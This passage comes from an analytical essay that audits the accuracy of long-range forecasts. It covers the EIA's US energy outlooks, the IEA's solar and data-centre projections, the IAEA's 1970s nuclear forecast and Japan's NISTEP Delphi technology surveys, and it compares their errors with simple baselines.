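Nuclear output was easy to project, so the Outlook's apparent success with it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. American reactors produced between 769 and 809 billion kilowatt-hours every year from 2006 to 2021. Assuming no change from 2006 would have given an average error of 1.6%. The 2007 edition missed by 4.2% because it expected output to grow.

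Solar and coal have almost the same average error, which is misleading. The 2007 edition projected 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours of solar power for 2021, 98% below the 163.7 billion the country generated. Its coal projection for the same year was 184% too high. Coal's percentage error was larger, but the coal projection was less than three times actual coal generation, while the solar projection was about one forty-seventh of actual solar generation. Forecasters of world solar power made similar underestimates.

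Of the 136 coal projections, 133 (97.8%) were too high. These errors were far from independent, because the projections came from only sixteen editions, each built on much the same model as the one before.

The agency's record had once looked much better. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, published before the shale drilling boom, put the average error of editions made with the same modelling system at 2.3% for total energy, 4.8% for coal consumption and 3.6% for net petroleum imports. By 2022 those figures had grown to 9.2%, 36.0% and 487.5%. Some of the growth came from longer horizons, since the earlier audit could only check projections made a few years before, but the markets had also changed. A reader of the earlier audit could reasonably have concluded that the agency could project coal use to within about 5%, which proved wrong.

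### Where 487.5% comes from

Net petroleum imports (imports minus exports) peaked at 4,580 million barrels in 2005, fell to 244 million in 2019, and were negative in 2020 and 2021. The 2003 edition had projected 6,598 million barrels for 2021, but the actual figure was −60 million. Dividing the miss by 60 million gives an error of about 11,100%.

The agency's 487.5% is the average error over 396 projections. In its year-by-year figures, the 20 projections for 2021 account for half of the summed percentage errors, and those for 2019 to 2021 account for 87%. The percentages also misrank the years. The average miss was smaller in 2021 than in 2020 (2,874 million barrels against 3,740 million), but the percentage error was three times as large.

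The WAPE measure described earlier gives an error of about 67%, which readers can compare with the other figures in the table. This is still a serious failure. Every edition from 1998 to 2018 projected that the United States would remain a net importer of petroleum through 2020.

### A mistake in the audit itself

In the commentary on its results, EIA wrote that its projections for natural gas generation were "higher than actuals" by about 19.8%. But in its own table, only 11 of the 136 projections (8.1%) were too high, and a few lines earlier EIA had listed natural gas among the sources it underestimated.

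The detailed figures show that the table is correct, not the sentence. The 2010 edition, for instance, projected 639 billion kilowatt-hours of gas generation for 2014, but the country generated 1,127 billion. A journalist who quoted the sentence would have reported the reverse of what happened and missed a major change in American energy.

The slip is easy to understand, because an average absolute difference has no direction and anyone describing it in words has to add one. The agency also added directions for coal ("higher") and solar ("under"), and got those right. An auditor should therefore take the direction of an error from the individual projections, never from a summary. That was possible here only because the agency had printed every projection from every edition next to the outcome.

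### Why the projections missed

Power stations have to generate what customers use, so an error in one source of electricity must show up somewhere else. The 2007 edition's figures for 2021, in billions of kilowatt-hours, show how the errors fit together:

| | Projected | Actual | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,554 | 899 | +1,655 |
| Natural gas | 1,053 | 1,575 | −522 |
| Wind | 51 | 380 | −328 |
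| Solar | 4 | 164 | −160 |
| Nuclear | 886 | 778 | +108 |
| Hydroelectric | 307 | 260 | +47 |
| Total electricity sales | 4,580 | 3,795 | +785 |

Of the excess coal power in the projections, 47% was electricity that turned out not to be needed. Natural gas replaced another 32%, and wind and solar replaced 30%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the agency also overestimated nuclear and hydroelectric power, which offsets about 9%. This accounting can't prove causation, but it suggests that even a perfect projection of wind and solar would have left most of the coal error in place.

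The demand error came partly from an outside input, the 2007 edition's assumption that the economy would grow by 2.95% a year up to 2021. After the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, the actual rate was 1.67%. Each edition also assumed that policy would stay as it was at the cutoff date, but Congress and the regulators kept tightening efficiency standards for appliances, cars and buildings. This is probably the main reason why the projections of energy used per dollar of GDP were too high 96% of the time.

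The gas error came from shale. From about 2008, drillers who combined long horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing got far more gas out of shale rock than the models allowed for, and the price collapsed. The 2009 edition's projected gas price for 2019 was 184% too high. Power companies switched from coal to the cheaper fuel, and drillers then used the same methods to raise oil production, which turned the country into a net exporter of petroleum. In its latest retrospective, EIA notes that gas production in some years exceeded even the projection in the case designed to show abundant supply. The frozen-policy assumption does not excuse these errors, because the surprise was mainly technological.

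For wind and solar, the effects of policy and technology are hard to separate, because Congress kept extending the tax credits while costs fell faster than the agency assumed. The 2015 edition projected 52 billion kilowatt-hours of solar power for 2021, and the 2016 edition projected 115 billion. The wind projection rose from 232 billion to 434 billion, above the actual 380 billion. Congress extended the credits between the two editions, but the agency was also revising its assumptions about renewables, so neither change alone explains the increases.

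Oil prices were the hardest input to predict. The 2000 edition projected a price for 2011 that was 73% too low, and the 2012 edition projected a price for 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced driving, that was 266% too high.

Weighing these causes properly would require the second scoring described earlier, which Koomey and colleagues recommended for energy models, according to *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020). The agency's retrospectives only compare published projections with outcomes. Its modelling system is now open source, so outsiders could in principle rerun it for recent editions.

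Assuming that current policy will continue also makes the central case jump whenever federal policy changes. The 2025 edition projected carbon dioxide emissions for 2050 that were 17% lower than in the 2023 edition. Joseph DeCarolis, who had led the agency, attributed this largely to the Inflation Reduction Act (a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy), new regulations and cheaper renewables and batteries, according to Latitude Media's *EIA long awaited annual report released under difficult circumstances*. A few months later, Congress ended many of the subsidies early. Policy is also now the main reason the cases for cars differ. In the 2026 outlook, electric vehicles make up 40% to 46% of the light vehicles on the road in 2050 if the 2024 limits on exhaust emissions stay in force, and about 18% if they don't.

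### Ranges built from past errors

Each outlook surrounds the central case with side cases, such as high and low economic growth, but gives no probability for any of them. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested whether the agency's own past errors could supply the missing odds. The idea is old, and the "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps works the same way. In its simplest form it takes three steps. Calculate the percentage error of every past projection. Group the errors by horizon, so that all the five-year-ahead errors sit together. Then take the standard deviation of each group, s, and draw a bell curve of that width around the new projection, P. For most quantities the 95% range is:

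P × (1 − 1.96 s) to P × (1 + 1.96 s)

For prices, s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of projected over actual, and the range is:

P × exp(−1.96 s) to P × exp(1.96 s)

In the 2022 audit, s is 0.046 for electricity sales five years ahead, so a projection of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours has a range of about 3,640 to 4,360 billion. That range is narrow enough to be useful to someone planning power lines. For oil prices, s is 0.617, so a projection of $80 a barrel has a range of about $24 to $268, which is too wide for a planner to rely on the $80.

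Kaack and colleagues built four versions of these ranges for 18 quantities, using outlooks and outcomes up to 2002, and tested them on the editions from 2003 to 2014. Their measure gave better scores to narrow ranges with the actual value near the middle. The bell curve based on past errors ranked first for 9 quantities and first or second for 14. The best methods all beat the agency's side cases. On average, the span from the lowest case to the highest contained only 14% of the actual values.

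The agency could fairly reply that it designed the side cases to show how sensitive the results are to one assumption at a time, not to give a range of likely outcomes, but many readers treat them as such a range. The assumptions about economic growth show why the range is so narrow. In the 2026 outlook, growth up to 2050 is 1.7% a year in the central case, 1.2% in the low case and 2.2% in the high case. The low and high cases are each 0.5 points from the central case, but the standard deviation of the agency's past errors on growth over fifteen years is 0.8 points. The economy grew by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, so growth at the same rate up to 2050 would be at the top of the range.

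Kaack and colleagues also compared the central case with a forecast of no change, which was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. For example, the 2005 edition projected that the country would use 126.5 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2021, but it used 97.3. The figure for 2004 was 100.1, so assuming no change would have been wrong by 3% instead of 30%. The test period favored the no-change forecast because demand had stopped growing, but a large model with hundreds of inputs ought to beat it more often than that.

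Correcting each new projection for the average past error made the central case less accurate for nearly all the quantities. This may be because some of the biases changed over time. In the earlier of the agency's two audits, only 34% of the coal consumption projections were too high, but by 2022 the share was 80%, so a correction for the early bias would have pushed later projections further from the truth. For energy used per dollar of GDP, more than 90% of the projections were too high in both audits. A correction probably makes sense only where the bias is likely to last because it comes from the design of the case, such as the assumption that policy won't change.

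The agency followed the advice to publish the spread of its errors, and the 2022 audit lists standard deviations for every horizon. The solar figure for fourteen years ahead, 0.002, is misleading. It comes from only two projections, which were 97.4% and 97.2% too low, and a standard deviation measures how far errors lie from their own average. A range based on it would have put a margin of less than half a per cent around a number that was wrong by a factor of more than thirty. Measuring the spread from zero would have given 0.97. Kaack and colleagues did not test their method on wind or solar power.

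The method also needs a record of past errors, and none exists for projections of electricity use by data-centre servers. Solar power was in roughly the same position when the 2007 edition came out. In the highest case of the 2026 outlook, servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050, 84% more than in the central case.

### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 EIA released a retrospective in a new form. It replaced the summary table, which gave average errors and the share of projections that were too high, with charts that compare old projections to outcomes and a short explanation of each trend. It also released a larger data file and an online viewer, which cover selected quantities in most of the cases published since 2005. The charts stop at 2030, and EIA has set no date for the next edition.

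The data file makes it easier to check whether actual outcomes fell within the range of the side cases. Earlier retrospectives covered only the reference case, so anyone who wanted to check this first had to collect the side cases, as Kaack and colleagues did. Now it takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet. The explanations also tell readers more about the causes of errors than a column of percentages could.

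The agency no longer gives readers an official score of its accuracy. The new text describes electricity prices as "generally close to" the projections, but readers have to calculate the error themselves, and an agency can dismiss an outsider's error rate more easily than one it published itself. The choice of years also affects the results. In the 2022 table, projections of coal prices since 1994 were more often too low than too high, whereas the 2026 retrospective reports that coal price projections were generally too high. Both statements can be true, probably because the new data leave out the editions before 2005, many of which projected prices that were too low. Someone who reads only the 2026 retrospective will get a different impression of the agency's usual errors.

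A month later, EIA renamed the reference case the Counterfactual Baseline. EIA explains in a footnote that people kept mistaking it for the agency's preferred or most likely case, and that the method of building it has not changed. The outlook now has no case that the agency calls the most likely, and EIA adds in its slides that the cases with different regulations do not indicate how likely those regulations are. When EIA measured its own errors, it used to treat the reference case as its best estimate, which gave critics a standard to judge it by. Researchers who can handle a large data file are better off after these changes, but a state official who wants one number and some idea of how far to trust it is worse off than in 2022.

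The outlook contains conditional projections from the current year to about 25 years ahead. In the 2022 audit, the average error ranged from about 4% for nuclear generation to about 50% for coal generation and gas prices, excluding net imports, for which percentage errors are not meaningful. The projections were usually too high for total energy and coal, and too low for oil production, gas generation, wind and solar. The agency has repeatedly checked its own projections and published the individual figures, but its latest check has no overall score.

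## International forecasts of solar and nuclear power

Official projections of solar power were also far too low outside the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis to protect their supplies, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. For most of this century, its central scenario projected almost no growth in yearly solar installations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when it forecast about thirteen times as much nuclear capacity for 2000 as the world had that year.

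Both agencies measure capacity, the most power that stations can produce at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large reactor. A gigawatt of solar panels generates much less electricity over a year than a reactor of the same capacity, because of night and clouds, but this does not affect comparisons of projected and actual solar capacity.

### The flat line

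A chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the IEA's solar record famous. It compares actual yearly installations with the projections in the IEA's outlooks for 13 of the 16 years up to 2017. Actual installations rise steeply, while the projections stay flat or fall. Hoekstra said in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017) that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract". The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey noted in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations but never seemed to change the trend that followed.

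The table shows three projections from the central scenario. The last column shows a simple baseline, which assumes that the average growth rate of the previous five years continues.

| Projection | Central scenario | Actual | Error | Growth-rate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, total capacity in 2024 | 180 GW | about 2,250 GW | 92% too low | about 4,400 GW, nearly double the actual |
| Early 2016, yearly additions | about 50 GW, then levelling off | over 600 GW in 2025 | at least 92% too low | about 430 GW in 2025, 30% too low |
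| 2018, yearly additions | slipping to 90 GW by 2035 | over 600 GW in 2025 | about 85% too low | about 690 GW in 2025, roughly 10% too high |

In early 2015, the world reached the 180 GW that the 2010 edition gave for 2024. The early 2016 figure comes from ScienceAlert and the 2018 one from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In a comment on the pv magazine article, James Wimberley wrote that he could beat the IEA with a "toy model" that extended the growth of the previous five years. His rule is a fair test because he proposed it before anyone knew the outcome. Annual installations had risen from about 30 GW in 2012 to about 100 GW in 2017, or 27% a year. Eight more years at that rate gives about 690 GW in 2025, which beat the IEA's forecast by a wide margin.

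The same rule does badly when it starts from a tiny base and runs for a long time, as the 2010 row shows. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond extended solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. In 2025 the share was about 4%. Even so, growth-rate baselines for solar power erred by much less than the IEA's forecasts did.

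Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland have done the most thorough audit, a peer-reviewed study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which they summarised in pv magazine. Projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but projections of renewable electricity, and solar power above all, were far too low. Even the scenarios that worked backwards from a climate goal were too low. In the 2022 edition's path to net-zero emissions, solar installations peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, but the world already added 593 GW in 2024.

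The good result for total demand deserves less credit than it seems to. Using the same data, Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, describes the growth of world energy demand as steady and almost linear, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. Anyone could have projected that by extending a straight line. Total demand also hides errors in its parts, as it did in the American outlook. Pielke notes that the 2006 to 2008 editions projected enormous growth in coal-fired generation, and that the IEA had substantially lowered this projection by 2010.

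Lopez and colleagues are not neutral judges either. Their research group has published a path to 63.4 terawatts (63,400 GW) of solar capacity, about four times the IEA's most ambitious figure, and they expect installations to reach 1,000 GW a year before 2030. Melodie de l'Epine (2026), who manages market analysis for a solar research programme linked to the IEA, thinks the world cannot install that much a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. This does not affect their calculations about the past, which agree with Hoekstra's.

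### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The IEA tells its critics that its projections were never forecasts. Its 2025 outlook stresses that no scenario in it "should be regarded as a forecast", according to Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. The scenarios are conditional projections. The Current Policies Scenario counts only policies already in law, much like the frozen-policy assumption in the American outlook. The Stated Policies Scenario, the successor to the central scenario in the table, adds plans that governments have announced and the IEA considers likely to go ahead.

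Readers have mostly ignored the distinction. The Kleinman Center's *Unpacking IEA’s World Energy Outlook 2017* (2017) described the central scenario as "a likely global energy trajectory". Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, wrote that solar generation "will quadruple by 2030". After the 2025 edition, RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reported that many people were asking which scenario was the most likely, a natural question because a government can build only one electricity grid.

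The IEA's conduct also weakens the defence. To build the Stated Policies Scenario, its analysts assess whether each government target can be met, given markets, infrastructure and finance, which is a judgement about what will happen. In 2020 the IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario, saying it was "difficult to imagine" the world following such a path. In doing so it ranked its scenarios by likelihood, even though it attached no numbers. It brought the scenario back in 2025 under heavy pressure from the United States, which pays 14% of the IEA's budget. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA also called sustained growth in coal demand "highly unlikely".

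Holding policy fixed doesn't imply a flat line. In 2010, when solar power needed subsidies nearly everywhere, it was reasonable to think that installations would stall without new ones. But costs kept falling, and a projection that held policy fixed should have let cheaper panels keep spreading. The IEA made this argument itself in 2025, writing that for technologies already spreading on their economic merits, business as usual would mean "continuing the current process of change and, in some cases, accelerating it". Hoekstra had in effect made the same complaint with his chart eight years earlier.

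The IEA also publishes a yearly report on renewables that it does call a forecast, which allows a cleaner test. In the IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017), its director expected renewable capacity to grow by about 1,000 GW by 2022. It grew by roughly 1,350 GW, so the forecast was about a quarter too low. Evans's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that in May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by 25%, only six months after the previous one. These forecasts missed by much less than the outlook did, partly because their horizons are shorter, but they were also too low, so the outlook's use of scenarios rather than forecasts can't fully explain its errors.

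### Has the direction of the error changed?

In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable capacity growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5%, to 4,600 GW. The IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) attributes the cut to policy changes in the United States and China. The United States was ending tax credits early and restricting permits, which halved the forecast for that country, and China was replacing fixed electricity prices for new plants with competitive auctions. The solar forecast resembled earlier ones. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA expected installations to come close to 600 GW in 2025, dip slightly from 2026 to 2028, and approach 700 GW in 2030.

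The forecast for 2025 was slightly low. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reported that the IEA later counted over 600 GW, and an industry association counted 664 GW. But the forecast was made in October of the same year, so it is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy.

The figure for 2026 looks too high. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that China's solar installations fell by almost 55% in the first nine months of the year. That comparison exaggerates the slump, because Chinese developers had rushed to finish projects before the rules changed in June 2025. But the IEA now expects the world's additions of all renewables to drop by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW. If wind and the other sources hold steady, solar installations would have to fall by about 90 GW, or some 15%, which is more than a slight dip. The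 agency projected too little solar power for two decades, but this time it may have projected too much. Wimberley's rule would have given more than 800 GW, which is much further off.

It is hard to say exactly how wrong these forecasts are because counts of actual capacity disagree. The IEA's figures imply that the world added about 824 GW of renewables in 2025, while the International Renewable Energy Agency counted 692 GW, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Mundo gerará menos energia renovável pela primeira vez em cinco anos* (2026). The 132 GW gap is larger than the fall the IEA expects in 2026. Much of it probably comes from how solar capacity is counted. Panels produce direct current, which is converted to alternating current for the grid. Developers usually install more panel capacity than the converters can handle, so counting panels gives a higher total. De l'Epine calls this a continuing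 source of confusion in market statistics. Anyone who wants to score the 2030 forecast should decide now whose count to use.

The IEA's latest forecast, from November 2026, is for 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 level. The IEA is again forecasting flat annual additions, but this time the market has actually stopped growing, and nobody yet knows whether the pause will last.

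### Nuclear power in 2000

In 1974 the world had about 60 GW of nuclear capacity, and the IAEA expected about 4,450 GW by 2000. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW. The forecast implied growth of 18% a year, which was cautious compared with the growth of about a third a year since 1970, but capacity grew by only 7% a year.

The IAEA's forecast and the IEA's 2010 solar projection make a curious pair:

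| | Solar capacity in 2024 | Nuclear capacity in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 180 GW (IEA, 2010) | 4,450 GW (IAEA, 1974) |
| Actual | about 2,250 GW | about 350 GW |
| Percentage error | −92% | +1,170% |
| Projection against actual | 12.5 times too low | 12.7 times too high |
| "No change" | 98 times too low | 6 times too low |
| Growth rate continues | 2 times too high | several hundred times too high |

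The two agencies were wrong by almost the same factor, although the percentages make the nuclear forecast look far worse. The IEA arguably did worse, because its solar forecast covered 14 years and the IAEA's nuclear forecast covered 26. The last two rows show that the lesson from solar power, that forecasters should trust the growth rate, does not always hold. For nuclear power, extending the growth rate gave an absurd answer, and assuming no change was more accurate than the IAEA's forecast.

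Nuclear capacity grew more slowly than forecast for several reasons. Electricity demand in rich countries had been doubling about every ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis. Reactors took longer to build and cost more than planned, high interest rates made the delays expensive, and rules became stricter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 1980 an international study hosted by the IAEA had lowered the forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 to between about 850 and 1,200 GW outside the communist countries, which was still three or four times too high.

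The IAEA has issued low and high estimates of nuclear capacity every year since 1981, and in 2007 it published a review of the first 25 years. Most official bodies review their own forecasts less than this. But the review starts with the 1981 estimates, so it leaves out the forecasts of the early 1970s, which were the worst.

### Mission or method

The agencies' missions might explain both errors. The IAEA's statutory objective is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to the world's prosperity, and the agency forecast too much nuclear power. Oil importers founded the IEA to manage oil supplies, and it forecast too little solar power, which competes with fossil fuels.

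A bias toward fossil fuels is a poor explanation for the IEA's errors. The American EIA, which has a different mission, also underestimated solar power, and both bodies did so when many of their member or sponsoring governments were paying people to install it. The IEA has been too optimistic about nuclear power, which is not a fossil fuel. Pielke found that world nuclear output had trailed every one of the IEA's goal-driven scenarios since 2010. Governments are partly to blame for missing those goals, but a body protecting oil and coal would be unlikely to set them.

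This explanation works better for the IAEA, which has a duty to promote nuclear power, but it is not enough by itself. Any excessive enthusiasm was not limited to the IAEA, because electricity companies in the United States had no such duty and were risking their own money, yet they ordered so many reactors that they later cancelled more than a hundred.

Both agencies relied on what governments and companies said they planned to build, which may explain more of the error. Such plans are a sensible starting point, but they tend to overstate nuclear growth and understate solar growth. When a government announces twenty reactors, that is the most it hopes to build, because each one needs a site, a decade and billions of dollars, and any of them can fail. Solar targets have more often been minimums, since factories make panels by the million and households and businesses can buy them without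 waiting for the plan. China, the largest market, is on course to reach its 2035 target for wind and solar power five years early, which the IEA describes as part of a "track record of early delivery". The agency seems to have adjusted its forecasts accordingly, and now expects China to exceed its 2030 target by almost 30%.

Lopez and colleagues also suggest that the IEA's model leaves out much of what would let a grid absorb more solar power. As far as they could tell, it includes utilities' large batteries but not those in homes and cars, and it includes little use of surplus electricity to produce fuels. These omissions could lower the model's figures for solar power in 2050, but they can hardly explain errors in the first five years of a forecast.

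An agency's mission probably matters more for whether anyone fixes an error. Hoekstra's chart was well known in the industry by 2018, but the forecast still showed a flat line. Funders can also influence which numbers get attention. In the 2025 outlook, the scenario that the United States had pressed for appeared before the one based on governments' stated plans.

The IEA's 2025 stated-policies projection for nuclear power is worth watching for the same reason. It shows nuclear output rising by 39% between 2024 and 2035, compared with less than 10% between 2000 and 2024. The projection may well be right this time, since many governments have new plans for nuclear power, but many also had such plans in 1974.

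### Electricity for data centres

In April 2025 the IEA published *Energy and AI*, a report on how much electricity data centres will use. It estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and its base case projected about 945 in 2030. Its projections for 2035 ranged from about 700 terawatt-hours if the growth of AI runs into obstacles to about 1,700 if it speeds up.

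Unlike in its solar projections, the IEA assumed here that growth would accelerate. Data centres' consumption had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, and six more years at that rate would give about 820 terawatt-hours in 2030, but the IEA assumed nearly 15% a year. One reason for caution was that earlier expectations of runaway electricity use by computers had proved wrong. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' consumption rose by only about 6% while their workload grew more than fivefold, because servers and cooling became more efficient. On the other hand, companies had begun to spend on a new scale. According to Argus, the IEA put investment in data centres in 2025 at $580 billion, more than the $540 billion going into oil supply.

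The forecast appears to be holding up so far. In its November 2025 outlook the IEA still expected consumption to double by 2030, according to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast that American electricity use would rise by close to 2% in 2026, with data centres among the main causes. Two per cent is about 80 terawatt-hours. The 2025 report projected that American data centres would add about 240 terawatt-hours over six years, or 40 a year, so they would have to account for about half of the increase. That is plausible, but the IEA also lists air conditioning and factories as causes, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

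It is too early to judge the forecast, and a clear judgement may never be possible, because no official body meters the world's data centres. The 415 terawatt-hours for 2024 is an estimate, and the figure for 2030 will be one too, quite possibly from the same agency using a later version of the same model. If its method misses some of the consumption in both years, the forecast could look accurate and still be wrong about the power stations that countries need.

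The IEA published conditional scenarios in its outlook and forecasts in its renewables reports, while the IAEA published long-range forecasts and later pairs of low and high estimates. These projections looked from one to 26 years ahead. The IEA's central scenarios put solar power 85% to 92% too low over seven to fourteen years, its 2017 forecast for renewables was about a quarter too low after five years, and the IAEA's 1974 forecast was nearly thirteen times too high. Projections were consistently too low for solar power, at least until 2025, and too high for nuclear power in the 1970s. The IAEA has reviewed its estimates since 1981. The IEA explains each year how its renewables forecast differs from the previous one, but outsiders have made most of the comparisons between its projections and what happened.

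## Japan's Delphi surveys of future technology

About every five years since 1971, Japan's government has asked thousands of experts when particular inventions will arrive, from cancer drugs to driverless tractors. The twelve surveys so far contain nearly 10,000 predictions. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth, and the government uses the results in preparing its five-year science plans. No other country has kept up such a series without a break, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions* (2011), a review of the early surveys by a NISTEP staff member.

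### How guesses become a date

Each prediction starts as a "topic", a sentence or phrase in which a panel of specialists describes a technology, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". For the 2019 survey, according to MEXT, the science ministry, a committee of 11 people and seven subject panels with 74 members worked through the previous survey's topics, a map of 895 active research areas, and the results of automated searches of government minutes and press releases. They settled on 702 topics. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) describes these as research issues "expected to be realized by 2050", so the panels mostly picked things they thought would happen.

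NISTEP then asks experts how important each topic is and when it will come true. Recent surveys ask both when the technology will work somewhere in the world, even if only in a laboratory, and when people in Japan will be able to use it. The second round follows a few weeks or months later. In 2019, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 answered the second.

The published date is a median. In the 2015 survey, NISTEP calculated it only from the years given by experts who said a topic would come true (Yokoo and Koshiba 2016, *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*). Experts who said it had already come true or never would, or who did not know, gave no year. If one of ten experts says never, four don't know, and the other five answer 2020, 2025, 2025, 2030 and 2040, the published date is 2025, although only three of the ten expected the technology by then.

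The second round has a modest effect. In the 2015 survey, it moved the median date for around a fifth of the topics, usually making it two or three years later, and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. More than 80% of individual answers about dates stayed the same, and those that changed mostly moved towards the most common answer. The narrower spread makes the group look more certain, but there is no sign that anyone has tested whether the second round makes the dates more accurate.

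The Delphi method can hide minority views that turn out to be right. In a survey a few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, some experts wrote that such materials might come early, but their comments had no effect on the median. NISTEP based its 2015 results on the first round alone, partly for this reason and partly because only 45% of the first-round experts answered again, compared with more than 80% in earlier surveys.

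The dates are much less precise than they look. Of the 931 topics in the 2015 survey with a first-round date for technical success, 607 had a median of exactly 2020 or 2025. Most of the experts seem to have meant "in about five years" or "in about ten years".

### Seventy per cent

In 2009 NISTEP asked the twelve panels working on its ninth survey to classify the 4,320 topics from its first five surveys as fully, partially or not realised. About 70% had been at least partially realised. Yokoo considers this good evidence that the surveys are reliable, especially as the panels sometimes include far-fetched topics or rival technologies that cannot all succeed.

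The surveys look less accurate when full successes are separated from partial ones. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* lists the verdicts that panels reached about 20 years after each survey. The last column shows the share of topics that experts had expected within roughly ten years.

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Expected soon |
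|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Full successes fell from 28% in the 1971 survey to 10% in the 1992 survey, while the total including partial successes rose from 64% to 68%. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that the experts forecast as well in 1992 as in 1971.

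Later surveys may have had fewer full successes partly because their topics were harder. By 1992 the panels had almost stopped asking about things that experts expected soon. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 1977 and 1982 surveys had more of these easy topics than the 1971 survey and still had fewer full successes. The panels also asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, and the share of such topics rose from 19% to 27%. These topics are hard to judge because "widespread" has no agreed threshold, so panels tend to mark them as partly realised. The number of full successes grows with time, but about 30% of topics stay unrealised even after several decades. Yokoo suggests that these were impossible on that timescale or had stopped mattering.

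NISTEP later commissioned a second check of 1,596 topics from the 1990s and 2001. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes the method, and NISTEP published its own report on the subject, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023). Researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. NISTEP's network of experts then received an online questionnaire about the topics that were hard to settle, and specialists with experience of the surveys made the final decisions. As in the first check, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part.

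The figures match partly by coincidence, because the two samples differ. The second sample included 147 topics from 1992 only because the 2009 panels had marked them as failures. Without them, the rate for the other 1,449 would be between 67% (if all 147 had since come true) and 77% (if none had). The second check also counted a topic only once if it appeared in both the 1997 and 2001 surveys, so a prediction that experts had postponed did not count as two failures.

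### What the rate leaves out

NISTEP defines partial realisation generously. A topic counts as partly realised if some of its contents have come true, or if it has come true "from some viewpoints". Yokoo lists thirteen topics from 1992 that came true more than five years early, all of which the panels had marked as only partly realised. One was that humanity would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance by 2016. The panels considered this partly realised in 2009, while the planet was still warming. Another was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts had expected in 2017 and the panels also considered partly realised in 2009.

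The judges came from the same community as the forecasters. The 2009 panels were writing the next survey's topics while they marked the old ones, and they had reason to view the exercise favourably. The second check was better because it began with documents. But the researchers had first marked most of the topics in the follow-up questionnaire as unrealised or unclear, so the questionnaire was more likely to raise the realisation rate than to lower it.

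A more basic problem is that the rate has no baseline. The panels chose topics they expected to come true, so a high rate may only show that they knew what their colleagues were working on. Predicting that every topic would eventually come true would have been right 70% of the time without any survey. NISTEP could compare its topics with a list from another source, such as research proposals or magazine articles from the same year, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

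The 2009 panels also did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo says this is because it is sometimes difficult to tell exactly when a topic came true. That is a fair point about a traffic control system that cities adopt gradually, but it doesn't justify dropping the comparison for every topic. Many topics have a clear date, and a five-year band would be precise enough for the rest. The comparison would have reflected well on the 1992 experts, for instance, who expected people to be searching and watching films and television from an electronic library by 2005, the year YouTube opened.

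Unless timing is counted, the 70% realisation rate does not measure how accurate the forecasts were, because shuffling the predicted years at random among the topics would not change it.

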